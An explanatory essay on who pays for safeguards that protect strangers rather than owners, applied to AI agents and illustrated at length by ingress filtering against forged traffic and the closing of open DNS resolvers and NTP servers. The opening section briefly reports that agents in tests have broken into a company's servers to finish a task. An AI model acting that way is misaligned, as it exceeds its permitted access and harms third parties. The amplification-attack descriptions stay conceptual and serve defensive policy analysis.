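# Who pays to stop AI agents from harming third parties rather than their owners

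## Why protection that benefits others is undersupplied

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with limited human direction. Its owner can set limits on it. A spending limit protects the owner, who would otherwise pay for anything the agent bought by mistake. A limit on which outside systems the agent may contact does much less for the owner and mainly protects strangers. These might include a clinic whose booking page the agent could swamp with requests, or a company whose servers it could break into to finish its task, as agents have already done in tests. Although the two limits might cost the same to set up, most owners will want the spending limit, and it is much less clear who will pay for the limit on contact.

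The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and benefits from it, which is roughly what people mean by its owner. A user gives the agent instructions. The user and the deployer are often the same person, but a bank that offers an agent to its customers is one deployer with many users. A third party, or outsider, is anyone else the agent affects. Developers, deployers and users deal with one another, so they can use prices and contract terms to settle who pays for which safeguard. Outsiders have usually made no agreement with any of them, and may not learn that the agent exists until after it has harmed them.

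Economists call this kind of damage an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and that the decider therefore tends to ignore. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020), a study of internet providers, uses a definition in which the market price does not reflect the effect on the third party. Pollution is the standard comparison. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore) likens insecure computers to air pollution and traffic jams because people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. More recently, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses the phrase "externality of action" for AI agents.

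Owner-protecting controls are safeguards that mainly benefit the deployer, while outsider-protecting controls mainly benefit third parties. The categories can overlap. For example, a log of everything an agent did helps its owner find a fault and also helps a victim prove whose agent caused the harm.

### The buyer's sum

Security specialists met this problem long before anyone deployed AI agents. In early 2000, vandals took over poorly protected machines on university networks and used them to shut down Yahoo and other large websites. The economist Hal Varian (2000) noted in a newspaper column, *Managing Online Security Risks*, that the universities found this a nuisance but did not bear the bulk of Yahoo's costs. He blamed liability that was "so diffuse". Ross Anderson soon generalized the point in *Why Information Security is Hard*, arguing that problems are likely wherever the party able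 to protect a system is not the party that suffers when protection fails. He credited Varian with a comparison that people still repeat, in which a computer user will happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves but not even $1 to stop the same machine from attacking Amazon. The figures are illustrative, and Anderson and Moore used $20 instead of $100 when they retold the story a few years later.

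The reasoning fits in a line of algebra. Suppose a control costs *C*, saves its buyer *a* in expected losses and saves outsiders *b*. A buyer who looks only at its own accounts adopts the control if *a* exceeds *C*. Society gains if *a* + *b* exceeds *C*. Any control that passes the second test and fails the first is worth having and will go unbought. Now let the buyer expect to pay for outsiders' losses with probability *p*. It then adopts the control if

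*a* + *pb* > *C*.

If *C* = $100, *a* = $20 and *b* = $500, the control prevents $520 of losses for $100, a net gain of $420. But a buyer who never pays for outsiders' losses would be $80 worse off for installing it. The buyer benefits only if 500*p* exceeds 80, so *p* must exceed 16%. At 10%, the buyer saves $20 of its own losses and an expected $50 in claims, which is $30 less than the control costs.

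So the law does not have to catch every culprit. When a control is cheap relative to the harm it prevents, a modest chance of having to pay for that harm is enough incentive to adopt it. The chance must be much higher when the control costs nearly as much as it saves. If *b* were only $90, the control would still save $10 more than it costs, but *p* would have to reach about 89%. Some controls that protect outsiders are not worth their price. At *C* = $600, the same control would waste money no matter who paid for it. Moore makes this point about security in general in *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, arguing that some insecurity is acceptable because removing the last of it costs more than it saves.

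Another option is to raise *a* instead of relying on *p*. Anderson and Moore observe that two security protocols, SSH and IPsec, spread widely because each firm that adopted them gained something internally, whatever other firms did. More secure versions of the internet's naming and routing systems struggled because they offered much less to a firm adopting them alone. The rule is also crude in that *a* has to stand for everything the buyer cares about, including reputation and conscience. Some network operators stop forged traffic at their own expense, with no obvious return, which Lone and colleagues call "remarkable".

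Outsiders will find it close to impossible to bargain with a deployer for protection from its agents, even when people who stand to lose $500 could offer $100 and come out ahead. Nobody negotiates with a deployer they have never heard of over an agent that may never come near them. Ronald Coase argued in his 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost* that if bargaining were free, the parties would reach the efficient arrangement whichever of them the law held responsible, but he also stressed that bargaining is not free. The contract between developer and deployer won't provide the protection either if neither of them wants it. In *Security Economics of the Internet of Things*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) said of cheap connected cameras that "neither the buyer nor the seller cares".

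### What lowers the chance of paying

Strangers who cannot bargain beforehand can still sue afterwards, so *p* is above zero. Courts have two main rules for deciding who pays. Negligence makes a defendant pay for harm caused by its lack of reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay even if it took care. The economic study of these rules goes back to Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argued that accident law should aim to keep down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, later put much of this into mathematical form.

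Strict liability and negligence give a buyer different incentives to install the control. Suppose the control cuts outsiders' expected losses from $800 to $300, so that *b* is still $500. Under strict liability, the buyer faces a share of the $800 without the control or a share of the $300 with it, and the threshold for *p* stays at 16%. Under negligence, if a court would accept the control as reasonable care, installing it frees the buyer from the whole $800, and the threshold falls to 10%. Negligence therefore gives buyers a stronger incentive to take the particular precautions that courts look for. However, the remaining $300 falls on outsiders, and a deployer who doesn't bear that loss may run more agents than it should. Strict liability would correct this, but courts generally confine it to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability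 to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) disputes the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which everyday use of an agent would be unlikely to meet.

There is some evidence that people respond to *p*. Anderson reports a survey of fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until fraud became widespread. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. The comparison covers only a few countries, and the victims were the banks' own customers, who knew whom to blame.

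Strangers often don't know whose system harmed them, or can't establish it well enough to act. This poor attribution is the most basic thing that lowers *p*. The operator of a website that collapses under automated requests may see only a list of rented servers. The legal economists Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*.

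Even a victim who identifies the defendant may be unable to collect, because the defendant may not have enough money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed defendants who cannot pay all that they owe. An injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as it would one of $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. Its *p*, as defined above, therefore cannot exceed 30%, even if every victim sues and wins. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may also spend too little on making it safe. A start-up whose agents can reach thousands of outside systems is in much the same position.

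In Shavell's model, an injurer with few enough assets takes no care under strict liability, and takes more care as its assets increase. Negligence does better at intermediate levels of wealth, because proper care removes the threat of liability entirely instead of making it less likely. But this ranking depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than money. A later reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence does. One explanation is that a firm facing ruin loses little by spending on precautions, since a large judgment would have taken the money anyway. Most controls on agents cost money, so the reply may be the better guide here.

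Insurance alone does not solve the problem of injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. If an injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000 of harm, seven-tenths of its premium would go towards losses it would never have paid itself. It may therefore rationally buy less cover, or none.

Some losses are also too small to sue over. A business that lost the $500 in the example might conceivably make a claim, but if five hundred people each lost a dollar, none of them would, even with clear evidence and a rich defendant. These obstacles also multiply. Suppose victims can trace the agent half the time, half of those who trace it win in court, and the defendant can pay half of what it then owes. Together, these odds make *p* only 12.5%, and the buyer in the example decides against buying the control.

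### When one gap is enough

So far the benefit *b* has belonged to a single buyer's decision. Often it depends on what everybody else does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the picture of a city wall. If safety depends on the wall's overall strength, every builder's work adds something. If the enemy will come over at the lowest point, safety depends on whoever did the least, and this is the weakest-link case. (Varian's remaining case, "best shot", is a city with several walls where only the highest counts.)

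In his model, each participant weighs the cost of its own effort against the value it would get from a system that works. When reliability depends on the participants' total effort, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. In the weakest-link case, the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, since effort above that level adds nothing. Adding participants makes the total-effort system more reliable and the weakest-link system less so, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very costly. If all participants were identical, the weakest-link case would reach the social optimum, so its shortfall comes from differences in how much they have at stake. A network or deployer that loses nothing when a stranger is attacked would prefer to make no effort.

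Some controls protect victims only if every network adopts them. Suppose attackers can reach their victims through any of a hundred networks, and a control costs each network $100. Because attackers move to whichever network is still open, victims lose $50,000 a year until all hundred adopt the control. Full adoption costs $10,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm a year, or $500 per network. If only ninety networks adopt the control, they spend $9,000 and prevent no harm. If each network's control instead prevented $500 of harm regardless of what the others did, those ninety would prevent $45,000 a year.

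When a system is only as secure as its weakest member, the operator of one open network among ten can fairly argue that closing its gap alone would have prevented nothing. Varian shows that strict liability does not in general produce the right effort in this weakest-link case, but that a negligence rule can. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and anyone who falls short pays the others' costs when the system fails. If everyone else meets the standard, meeting it is also the cheapest option for the last participant. Everyone could still end up doing very little, so the standard is useful partly because it gives participants one level to converge on.

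Most real cases are mixed. Lone and colleagues class the filtering of forged internet traffic as a weakest-link problem, because even a handful of networks without it keep the attack possible. They add that early adopters still help by reducing the number of places from which anyone can launch an attack, but that outsiders often cannot see whether a network filters, so filtering has little effect on its reputation. Controls on agents probably also vary in how much they depend on what others do. A deployer that stops its agent from flooding other people's websites with requests removes that harm regardless of what other deployers do. A developer whose model refuses to help with break-ins achieves less if the attacker can switch to a model that does not refuse.

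### Ways to move the cost

Varian's column takes the usual position in legal economics that liability belongs with whoever can best manage the risk. He thought it pointless to charge home users for attacks launched from their hijacked computers, since the average user was "essentially clueless" about preventing them, and proposed charging the network operator instead. In a later paper he notes, following Shavell, that putting all the liability on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost is correct only in rather special circumstances, such as when the parties' efforts add together. With AI agents, that party may differ from one control to the next, because the developer decides how the model behaves and the deployer decides which systems it can reach.

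Six instruments can shift the cost, and each changes a different part of the buyer's calculation. Publicity about who lacks a control raises *a*, if customers or business partners care enough to go elsewhere. A default setting lowers *C*, because the developer builds the control once and a deployer would have to make an effort to remove it. Purchasing rules, under which a large customer such as a government refuses products without the control, add lost sales to the cost of leaving it out. Regulation requires the control or imposes fines for its absence, so it can reach a deployer whom no victim could trace or afford to sue. Liability raises *p* directly. Insurance replaces an uncertain future court judgment with a premium payable now, which the insurer can reduce for customers who install the control.

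Regulation and liability have different weaknesses. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that regulators know too little about the risk, and that injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. In the model, either approach can work better in a given case, but using both is generally better than relying on one. Combining them is less reassuring when both weaknesses are severe. Moore thought in 2010 that computer security had reached this point, because firms concealed incidents, regulators had not yet found a compliance regime that significantly improved security, and the firms responsible often escaped liability or could not pay in full. He proposed compulsory disclosure as an alternative, but warned that better information will not necessarily fix a problem whose costs fall on somebody else.

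## Ingress filtering: networks that could stop forged traffic

Network operators have known for nearly thirty years that their customers can send traffic under somebody else's address. An operator can stop this at its own border, but almost all of the benefit goes to strangers. People who wanted operators to act have tried publicity, a voluntary pledge and encouragement in the terms of research grants. Researchers have been measuring since 2005 which networks block this traffic, so the record of how these attempts turned out is unusually long.

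### How a forged address turns servers on a victim

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying a destination address and a source address. Routers need only the destination address to deliver a packet. The sender's machine fills in the source address, and nothing in the internet's basic design checks it, so a sender can use someone else's address, which is called spoofing.

A false source address hides the sender and, more usefully for an attacker, determines where replies go. The attacker collects a list of servers that answer requests from anyone, such as open DNS resolvers, which look up website names. The attacker sends each server a short request with the victim's address as the source, and the servers' replies fill up the victim's connection. If the attacker picks requests that produce long replies, the flood is far larger than the traffic the attacker sent. Labovitz (2021),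 in *Tracing Volumetric DDoS to its Booter / IPHM Origins*, described an attack through about 65,000 DNS servers that produced between 1 and 2 terabits per second from roughly a hundredth as much incoming traffic. In 2018 attackers used a different kind of server against the code-hosting site GitHub. Lone, in *SAV*, puts the traffic at 1.35 terabits per second and the outage at about 20 minutes.

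The victim of such an attack sees only the addresses of the servers that replied, and the people who run those servers see requests that seem to come from the victim. The provider that connects the attacker's machine to the internet is best placed to notice the forgery, because it knows which addresses it has given its customers. If a customer sends a packet with GitHub's address as the source, the provider can tell at once that the address is false and drop the packet. A few networks further along, the same packet looks much like any other. Engineers call this check ingress filtering, because the provider applies it where a customer's traffic enters its network.

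A network that filters this way can still receive forged packets from elsewhere and can still be attacked. In the earlier sum, the buyer's own saving *a* is therefore close to zero, while the outsiders' saving *b* may be very large.

### The standard and its running costs

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, described ingress filtering in RFC 2827, published in May 2000. Operators usually call the document BCP 38, after its number in a series titled "Best Current Practice". It advises operators to check each packet's source address against a set of permitted addresses at the edge of the network. No one fines operators for ignoring this advice.

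The check is easy when a customer has one provider. It gets harder when a company buys connections from two providers, A and B, receives addresses from both, and sends most of its outgoing traffic through B. Packets with A's addresses then arrive at B and look forged, although they are genuine. RFC 3704 (also BCP 84), published in 2004, covers this case.

An operator has two main ways to filter. It can keep an access list of the addresses each customer may use. BCP 84 calls these lists "the most bulletproof solution when done properly", but someone has to update them whenever a customer acquires new addresses. Or it can use a reverse-path check, which relies on the router's own routing table. In the strict version, the router accepts a packet only if its best route back to the source address uses the connection the packet arrived on. This would drop the genuine packets in the example if B's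 best route to A's addresses ran through A. The feasible version accepts a packet if any route the router knows back to the source uses that connection, but it would also drop the genuine packets if the company had never announced to B the addresses it got from A.

Filtering takes engineers' time and some router capacity. Claffy and Luckie (2020), in *Augment Spoofer Project to Improve Remediation Efforts (ASPIRE)*, point out that a filter that contains a mistake or isn't kept current can also discard packets from the operator's own customers. Those customers will complain, while the strangers who are harmed when there is no filter don't know whom to complain to.

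But this difficulty explains less than operators might suggest. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019), calculated that 38.2% of all networks were at the edge of the internet and had a single provider. That provider could switch on the feasible check without losing genuine traffic, as long as the customer announced all its addresses. Among the 438 such networks with test results, forged packets got out of 21.5%, compared with 25.2% of all networks tested.

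### Counting the networks that filter

An outsider can scan a network for many kinds of weakness, but missing filters are hard to detect. If no forged packets arrive from a network, the network may be dropping them, or nobody inside may have sent any. To find out, someone has to send a forged packet from inside and see whether it gets out.

Since 2005, the Spoofer project has used volunteers to test whether networks filter forged traffic. CAIDA, an internet measurement centre at the University of California San Diego, now runs it. A volunteer installs a program that sends packets with forged source addresses to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, the volunteer's network is not filtering them. In May 2016 the project released a version that runs in the background and tests each new network the computer joins. Test sessions rose from an average of 174 a month to more than 10,000.

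Luckie and colleagues report that in the year to August 2019, forged packets got out of at least one part of 25.2% of the networks tested. Among networks using IPv6, the newer form of internet address, the figure was 32.1%. "Network" here means an autonomous system, which is a set of addresses under one routing policy. A large company may have several.

The researchers then compared these results with one week in May 2006, when an article on the technology site Slashdot prompted 1,057 tests. They excluded computers behind routers that rewrite addresses, as most home routers do. Between the two periods, the share of address blocks with no filtering fell from 18.3% to 14.9%, but the share of networks with at least one open block rose from 20.4% to 30.5%. Some of that rise is probably because the later period lasted a year rather than a week, and a single failed test was enough to count a network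 as open. The researchers concluded that filtering had not measurably increased in a decade.

Volunteers who run security tests may well use better-managed networks than most people do. Newer methods don't need volunteers. They exploit a fault in some routers, which forward packets after changing only the destination address. A researcher can send such a router an ordinary packet from outside the network, and the router forwards it with the researcher's address still in place as the source. That address is now false, because it doesn't belong to the network the packet is leaving. *OSAVRoute*, a paper by Wang, Li and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, used this fault to follow packets step by step and see where they stopped. Its tests of 3,310 networks in March and April 2025 found no filtering at all in 84.2%.

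The gap between 25% and 84% arises because the two methods reach different networks, and does not mean that operators have abandoned filtering since 2019. The remote method works only on networks that contain a badly configured router, and the volunteer method only on networks where somebody cares enough to run a test. Members of MANRS, a voluntary pledge on routing security, made up 1.7% of all networks, 4.3% of those in the remote sample and 23.9% of those that volunteers had tested. Where the two methods tested the same blocks of addresses, their results agreed at least 99.4% of the time.

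*Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, a March 2026 IETF working draft by Wang, Li and colleagues, reports a similar split within one set of measurements. In January 2026, only 11.0% of tested networks filtered consistently for the older IPv4 addresses, while 80.5% did for IPv6. The IPv6 figure comes entirely from tests run from inside networks, whereas the IPv4 figure also includes remote tests. The real share of networks that filter is probably somewhere between these figures, but it is hard to be more precise.

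### What notices, lists and pledges changed

Luckie and colleagues emailed 1,877 private notices to failing networks between February 2016 and December 2018, many of them in bursts. They rarely got an answer, and fixes did not surge after the bursts. In April 2018 they started posting monthly lists of failing and newly fixed networks to the mailing lists that operators in each region read, beginning with North America and the Netherlands. Fixes rose from 10.6 a month to 21.5 and did not fall when the private notices stopped.

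The evidence that public shaming gets networks to block forged traffic is weaker than it looks. The researchers had no comparison group and could not retest networks themselves. They counted a fix when forged packets got through in one volunteer's test and failed to get through in a later test from the same place, so more testing produces more recorded fixes even if operators behave as before. The public lists probably led to more testing. Luckie and colleagues noticed that a growing share of users kept their results private after the lists began, and suspected that these were operators checking their own networks.

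Dividing the fixes by the number of failing networks removes part of this problem. In Brazil, 14 of 67 failing networks (21%) made a fix in the year before the lists began there, and 52 of 168 (31%) did in the year after. The rate in the United States rose from 16% to 24%. However, Brazil's internet registry was also running a training programme for operators, and networks tested more often will still appear to fix more. The timing also raises doubts, since 35% of the fixes came within a week of the first failed test. Many of those operators had probably already decided to install a filter and were using the program to check their work.

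Even an individual fix can be doubtful. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026), which covers the United States and Canada, lists the hosting company ColoCrossing as fixed on 19 March and as letting forged packets out again on 20 March. One of the report's 26 failing networks belongs to the carrier Level 3, which first failed a test in March 2016 and failed again on 30 March 2026. A carrier of that size can fail because of a single customer's connection, so this need not mean ten years of general neglect, but eight years of monthly publicity have not closed the gap. Across the whole project up to August 2019, the researchers counted 352 address blocks with a fix and 4,480 with no sign of one.

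Private notices may have worked better when the recipient had something to lose. The project also tests inbound filtering, which drops packets that arrive from outside a network with a source address inside it. This filtering protects the network's own machines, and the researchers never published which networks lacked it because that would have shown attackers which ones were vulnerable. When they stopped sending private notices, inbound fixes dropped to one a month. The drop fits this explanation, but there were only 87 inbound fixes in all, and a burst of new ones in April 2019 had nothing to do with the project.

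The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, started MANRS, the pledge mentioned above, in 2014. By August 2019 the pledge had 205 participants, 159 of which had publicly committed to filtering. New members had to show a test result from a connection without an address-rewriting router, and only 11.1% of the member networks tested that way let forged packets out. Tests from behind such routers were more likely to come from visitors, and in those tests 25.0% of 108 member networks let forged packets out, compared with 22.0% of networks in general. Luckie and colleagues saw no evidence that members were any more likely to filter properly. But with only 108 networks, the true figure for members could easily have been anywhere from about 17% to 33%, so they might have missed a modest benefit.

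Later measurements do show a difference. A year on, Claffy and Luckie found that forged packets got out of 13.3% of member networks in the visitor-type tests, compared with 22.4% of networks generally. They were not much encouraged, because the share of participants committing to filter had meanwhile fallen from 78% to 60%. In the 2026 draft, 37.5% of member networks filtered consistently, compared with 10.1% of the rest. The draft makes no causal claim, but in their conference paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the change since 2019 to the pledge's continued efforts. That may be right, but operators that already filter can sign at no extra cost, so members would filter more than other networks even if signing changed nobody's behaviour.

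The US National Science Foundation tried a mild form of purchasing pressure. From 2014 to 2016, in its calls for proposals on campus networks, the foundation told universities that their plans should address forged traffic and encouraged them to run the Spoofer test. Luckie and colleagues looked at 22 awards and found that only four of the winners had run the test while applications were open. Three of the 22 still let forged packets out in 2019. Among ten universities that had won political science grants, two had run the test in the same period and none showed signs of letting forged packets out. The samples are small, and the foundation asked only for "potential adoption". The results show that a request nobody checks has little effect, but not what a firm funding condition would do.

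### Why any network filters

Even by the lowest measurements, about a tenth of networks filter consistently, and the volunteer tests suggest that most do. An operator that considered only its own finances would not filter forged traffic at all.

In CircleID's *Anti-Spoofing, BCP 38, and the Tragedy of the Commons* (2014), the network engineer Andrew McConachie argued that operators also benefit from filtering. They pay for the bandwidth that attacks use, he wrote, while filters are cheap and getting cheaper. He had talked with hundreds of operators and never met one who wanted more malicious traffic, if only because it attracts more bad actors.

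Brett Watson objected in the comments that a data centre that charges customers for excess bandwidth could make money from an attack. He added that the sending network might not even notice a reflection attack, because the traffic grows only after it has left. I think this is the weakest point in McConachie's case, because in the attack that Labovitz traced, the sending side carried about a hundredth of the flood. John Levine, another commenter, said large providers had told him they would be delighted to filter, but their biggest customers wouldn't let them. Those customers buy from several providers and could take their business elsewhere.

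Some filtering also protects strangers unintentionally. Home routers rewrite the source address of outgoing packets so that several devices can share one connection, and this usually stops forged addresses from getting through. In the 2019 tests, 51% of address-rewriting routers blocked the forged packets and 46% replaced the false address. Luckie and colleagues also often found computers restricted to a single address, mainly because the cable modem standard includes a way to enforce this. Address rewriting is rare with IPv6, so part of this accidental protection will disappear as networks switch to it.

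A study by Lone and colleagues suggests which operators filter better. It covered 334 internet providers in 61 countries, using volunteer tests and a remote method, and found evidence of missing filters at 250 of them. Many had filters in only part of their network. The factors in the study's regression accounted for about half of the variation in how much of each provider's address space was unfiltered. Larger providers mostly had a bigger unfiltered share, perhaps because they have more border routers to configure. The share was at least a quarter smaller at providers that had adopted RPKI, a system for signing routes that also helps other networks, and it was smaller in countries with better-developed communications. Revenue and subscription prices made no detectable difference.

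Providers with more open resolvers and similar servers on their networks also had more unfiltered space. The researchers treat such servers as a sign of poor upkeep, which is plausible, but their remote method uses misconfigured resolvers to find missing filters, so it is more likely to detect gaps at providers that have many of them. The regression also leaves out every provider with no detected gap, so it can't explain why some filter everywhere. I think providers that are diligent about one kind of upkeep tend to be diligent about others, and a company whose engineers sign their routes will probably filter as well. The extra cost of filtering would then be small for a well-run network and considerable for a badly run one.

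Self-interest is not enough by itself, since many operators have not installed inbound filtering, which would protect their own networks. It was much rarer than outbound filtering in the 2019 tests, with 67% of networks failing the inbound test somewhere, compared with about 30% for outbound filtering in similar tests. The 2026 draft also suggests this for IPv4, with 96% of networks failing somewhere on inbound filtering and 89% on outbound, although the two samples were very different.

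### A few dozen sources

A count of networks gives a small college the same weight as a company that rents servers to attackers. Labovitz, who worked for the router maker Nokia, used traffic records from cooperating providers to trace attacks back past the reflecting servers to where the forged requests first appeared. Most came from fewer than 50 hosting companies and regional providers. Several hosts openly advertised servers that could forge addresses, and more than 100 commercial services rented out attacks, typically for about $50 a month.

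He presented these results as preliminary, his employer sells protection against such attacks, and he could name a specific hosting company in only 40% to 50% of cases. In the rest, he could name only the nearest regional or long-distance provider. But if he is roughly right, getting thousands of ordinary networks to filter may matter less than getting a few dozen to stop letting forged traffic out. Publicity won't stop the hosts that sell forgery as a feature, since a public list would advertise them. The carriers that connect them to the rest of the internet have more power over them. Lone and colleagues mention Bitcanal, a company that several carriers and exchanges cut off after it repeatedly hijacked other networks' addresses.

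This reduces the weakest-link problem but does not remove it, because attackers can move to another host. Labovitz estimated that the capacity to send forged traffic was already about five times what the largest reported attacks had needed, so closing half the sources might leave the largest attacks as big as before.

### Liability and factory settings

Courts have not made up for the missing incentive. Luckie and colleagues give two reasons. A victim has to show which network the forged packets came from and prove economic harm, and US law generally presumes that networks are not responsible for traffic that merely passes through them. Identifying the network is especially hard because the lack of filtering also hides the source, leaving the victim with a list of other people's servers. In the earlier sum, *p* is therefore close to zero for the operators that most need a reason to act. Labovitz's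 tracing shows that the origin can be found, but he needed data from many providers, and a court would want the source identified more precisely than the nearest carrier.

Without liability, insurers have little reason to ask about filtering. Claffy and Luckie offered the Spoofer data to several companies that rate other firms' security risks. All said demand was too low to justify the investment unless regulators created more. Government purchasing has not created that demand either. The researchers heard second-hand that draft US rules for buying cloud services required filtering until the very end, when cloud providers called it "too hard to implement" and the requirement was removed. Many of those providers also sell protection against denial-of-service attacks.

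This is why Luckie and colleagues put their hope in equipment makers. Routers generally arrive with filtering switched off, so a network can lose its protection whenever somebody installs a new router. Operators told the researchers that they thought they had filters everywhere, then found gaps after an upgrade. At the internet industry's own technical meetings, organisers would often add a filter to the temporary wireless network after a private message, but the next meeting, a few months later, would open without one. Wang and colleagues found a national provider that had left 36 blocks of addresses open because its engineers believed their routers rejected any traffic not on the list, when the default was to allow it.

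Luckie and colleagues think that dropping forged packets by default is the only likely way to reach the long tail of networks that never respond to notices. They suggest that the US government could start by requiring this default from its own suppliers, who might then find it simpler to ship the same settings to all their customers.

They can cite no trial of such a default, so their case rests on operators' accounts and on research about defaults in other fields. The cable-modem standard is perhaps the closest precedent, but it deals with the easy case, a household with one provider. A router maker would also have to handle companies with two. If its default blocked such a company's genuine traffic, the maker would get the complaints, and someone would have to give it a reason to accept them.

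## Open DNS resolvers: servers used to attack strangers

A reflection attack needs a network that lets forged requests out and servers elsewhere that answer them. In 2014, open DNS resolvers were the most common of those servers. Closing one mainly protects strangers, as ingress filtering does, so the owner has little reason to do it. Yet closing resolvers has succeeded on a scale that ingress filtering has not. The number of open DNS devices fell from more than 25 million in 2014 to 1.4 million in 2026, according to APNIC's *On misusing transparent DNS forwarders For amplification attacks* (2026).

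### Why home routers answer strangers

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns website names into numeric addresses. When someone types in a name, their computer sends it to a resolver, usually one their internet provider runs. The resolver queries a chain of other servers, each responsible for part of the name, until one returns the address. Many devices that accept DNS queries only forward them. A home router, for instance, passes queries from the laptops and phones in the house to the provider's resolver.

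Google and Cloudflare deliberately run resolvers for the public. Most other open resolvers are open by mistake, because a manufacturer or administrator left a device accepting queries from the internet as well as from its own users. In *Going Wild*, Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues (2015) tried to identify the hardware behind the open resolvers they found, but only about a quarter, or 5.5 million, gave enough of a response. Of these, 34% were routers, modems and similar equipment, and another 31% were small embedded devices that they couldn't classify further. Within a week, more than half of all the open resolvers had left their original address, which is typical of home broadband.

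### From 20 megabits to a gigabit

A DNS reply can be much longer than the query, especially if the domain name's owner signs its records, because the reply may then include signatures and keys. *Forward to Hell* (Koch, Dolzmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a cautious example in which a 70-byte query produces a 2,800-byte reply, an amplification of 40 times. Cloudflare's *Good Web Security News* (2013) reports that more than 50 times is achievable. Most DNS queries are sent without any prior exchange between the two machines, so the resolver can't tell whether the source address is false.

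At 50 times amplification, an attacker who sends 20 megabits per second of forged queries directs 1 gigabit per second at the victim. With 70-byte queries, that takes about 36,000 queries a second. If the attacker spreads them over 1,000 resolvers, each one sends out 1 megabit per second, which its owner probably won't notice. If the attacker uses only ten, each sends 100 megabits per second, twice the median upload speed of a fixed broadband connection in early 2025. Koch and colleagues report that most attacks use between 10 and 1,000 reflecting servers, so the load on each owner's connection can range from too little to notice to more than a typical broadband connection can upload.

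### Advice, shaming and scans

In October 2008, the IETF addressed the problem with RFC 5358, *Preventing Use of Recursive Nameservers in Reflector Attacks* (Damas and Neves, 2008), also known as BCP 140. It recommended settings that restrict a resolver to its intended users. The document has the same standing as the advice on ingress filtering, and operators are equally free to ignore it. Members of the NANOG (2025) mailing list for network operators were still debating how much authority it has in July 2025. One called it "perfectly valid" but pointed out that publication did not make its recommendations perfect.

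In October 2012 Cloudflare, which sells protection against denial-of-service attacks, tried to reduce the number of open resolvers by publishing a list of the networks with the most. Four months later it reported a fall of more than 30% across the internet and credited the list. All 30 networks in its follow-up had improved, by between 19% and 40%. But the worst network on the list had only 2,925 open resolvers, while later scans found hundreds of thousands at a single provider, so Cloudflare was evidently counting a small part of the problem. It also didn't explain its method. If it retested a fixed list of addresses, some of the fall would come from devices moving to new addresses.

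In March 2013 attackers used open resolvers to flood Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, with traffic. Infoblox's *DoS Attacks Leveraging Open DNS Resolvers* puts the traffic at 300 gigabits per second. If the resolvers' responses were 50 times the size of the queries, the attackers would have needed to send only 6 gigabits per second. That year the network engineer Jared Mauch's Open Resolver Project was already scanning the whole internet for open resolvers.

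The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group, also scans for open resolvers. According to its *DNS Open Resolvers Report*, it queries devices for a name that it controls, and a device that returns the right answer is open. Shadowserver then sends the network's operator the device's address, the time of the test and an estimate of the minimum amplification. It can run this test from outside the network, whereas testing for forged traffic requires volunteers inside it. Koch and colleagues say that every address in the older IPv4 system can be scanned in under 45 minutes.

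### Time servers were fixed much faster

Network Time Protocol (NTP) servers keep computers' clocks accurate. Some popular versions of the software accepted a command called monlist, which returned a list of up to 600 recent clients. The reply could be 4,670 times as large as the request. *Exit from Hell*, a 2014 study by Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues, describes a campaign to get administrators to disable monlist. The researchers worked on public advisories with security organisations and the equipment maker Cisco. They gave lists of vulnerable addresses to computer emergency response teams and to contacts at hundreds of large internet providers.

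The number of time servers that accepted monlist fell 92%, from 1.65 million in mid-December 2013 to 126,000 ten weeks later. Over roughly the same period, the number of open DNS resolvers stayed between 23 million and 25.5 million.

The timing suggests that the campaign helped. The count held steady after a security company blogged about the attacks in late December. It fell 15% right after the first advisory and a partial list of addresses, then 43% in the week when the researchers twice sent out a complete list and two more advisories appeared. The many time servers that answered a less dangerous command provide a rough comparison. The same change of settings would have disabled both commands, and the advisories covered both, but the researchers sent out addresses only for monlist. The number of servers answering the milder command fell by about a third, or roughly 18% excluding the monlist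 servers.

Kührer and colleagues say they cannot prove what caused the improvement. Operators had other reasons to hurry, since monlist was by far the more dangerous command and in February 2014 attackers used time servers to flood a French hosting company with 400 gigabits of traffic per second. Personal contacts may also have mattered. Less than 3% of the vulnerable servers in the United States remained at the end, compared with 48% in Taiwan, where the researchers knew fewer people. But 35% remained in France, where they were better connected.

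Scanning alone had not been enough. In an article by Kühne on RIPE Labs, researchers recount that they recognised the danger of time servers in August 2009 and told private security groups they would regularly scan for open ones and pass the results to operators. More than four years later, over a million servers still accepted monlist requests.

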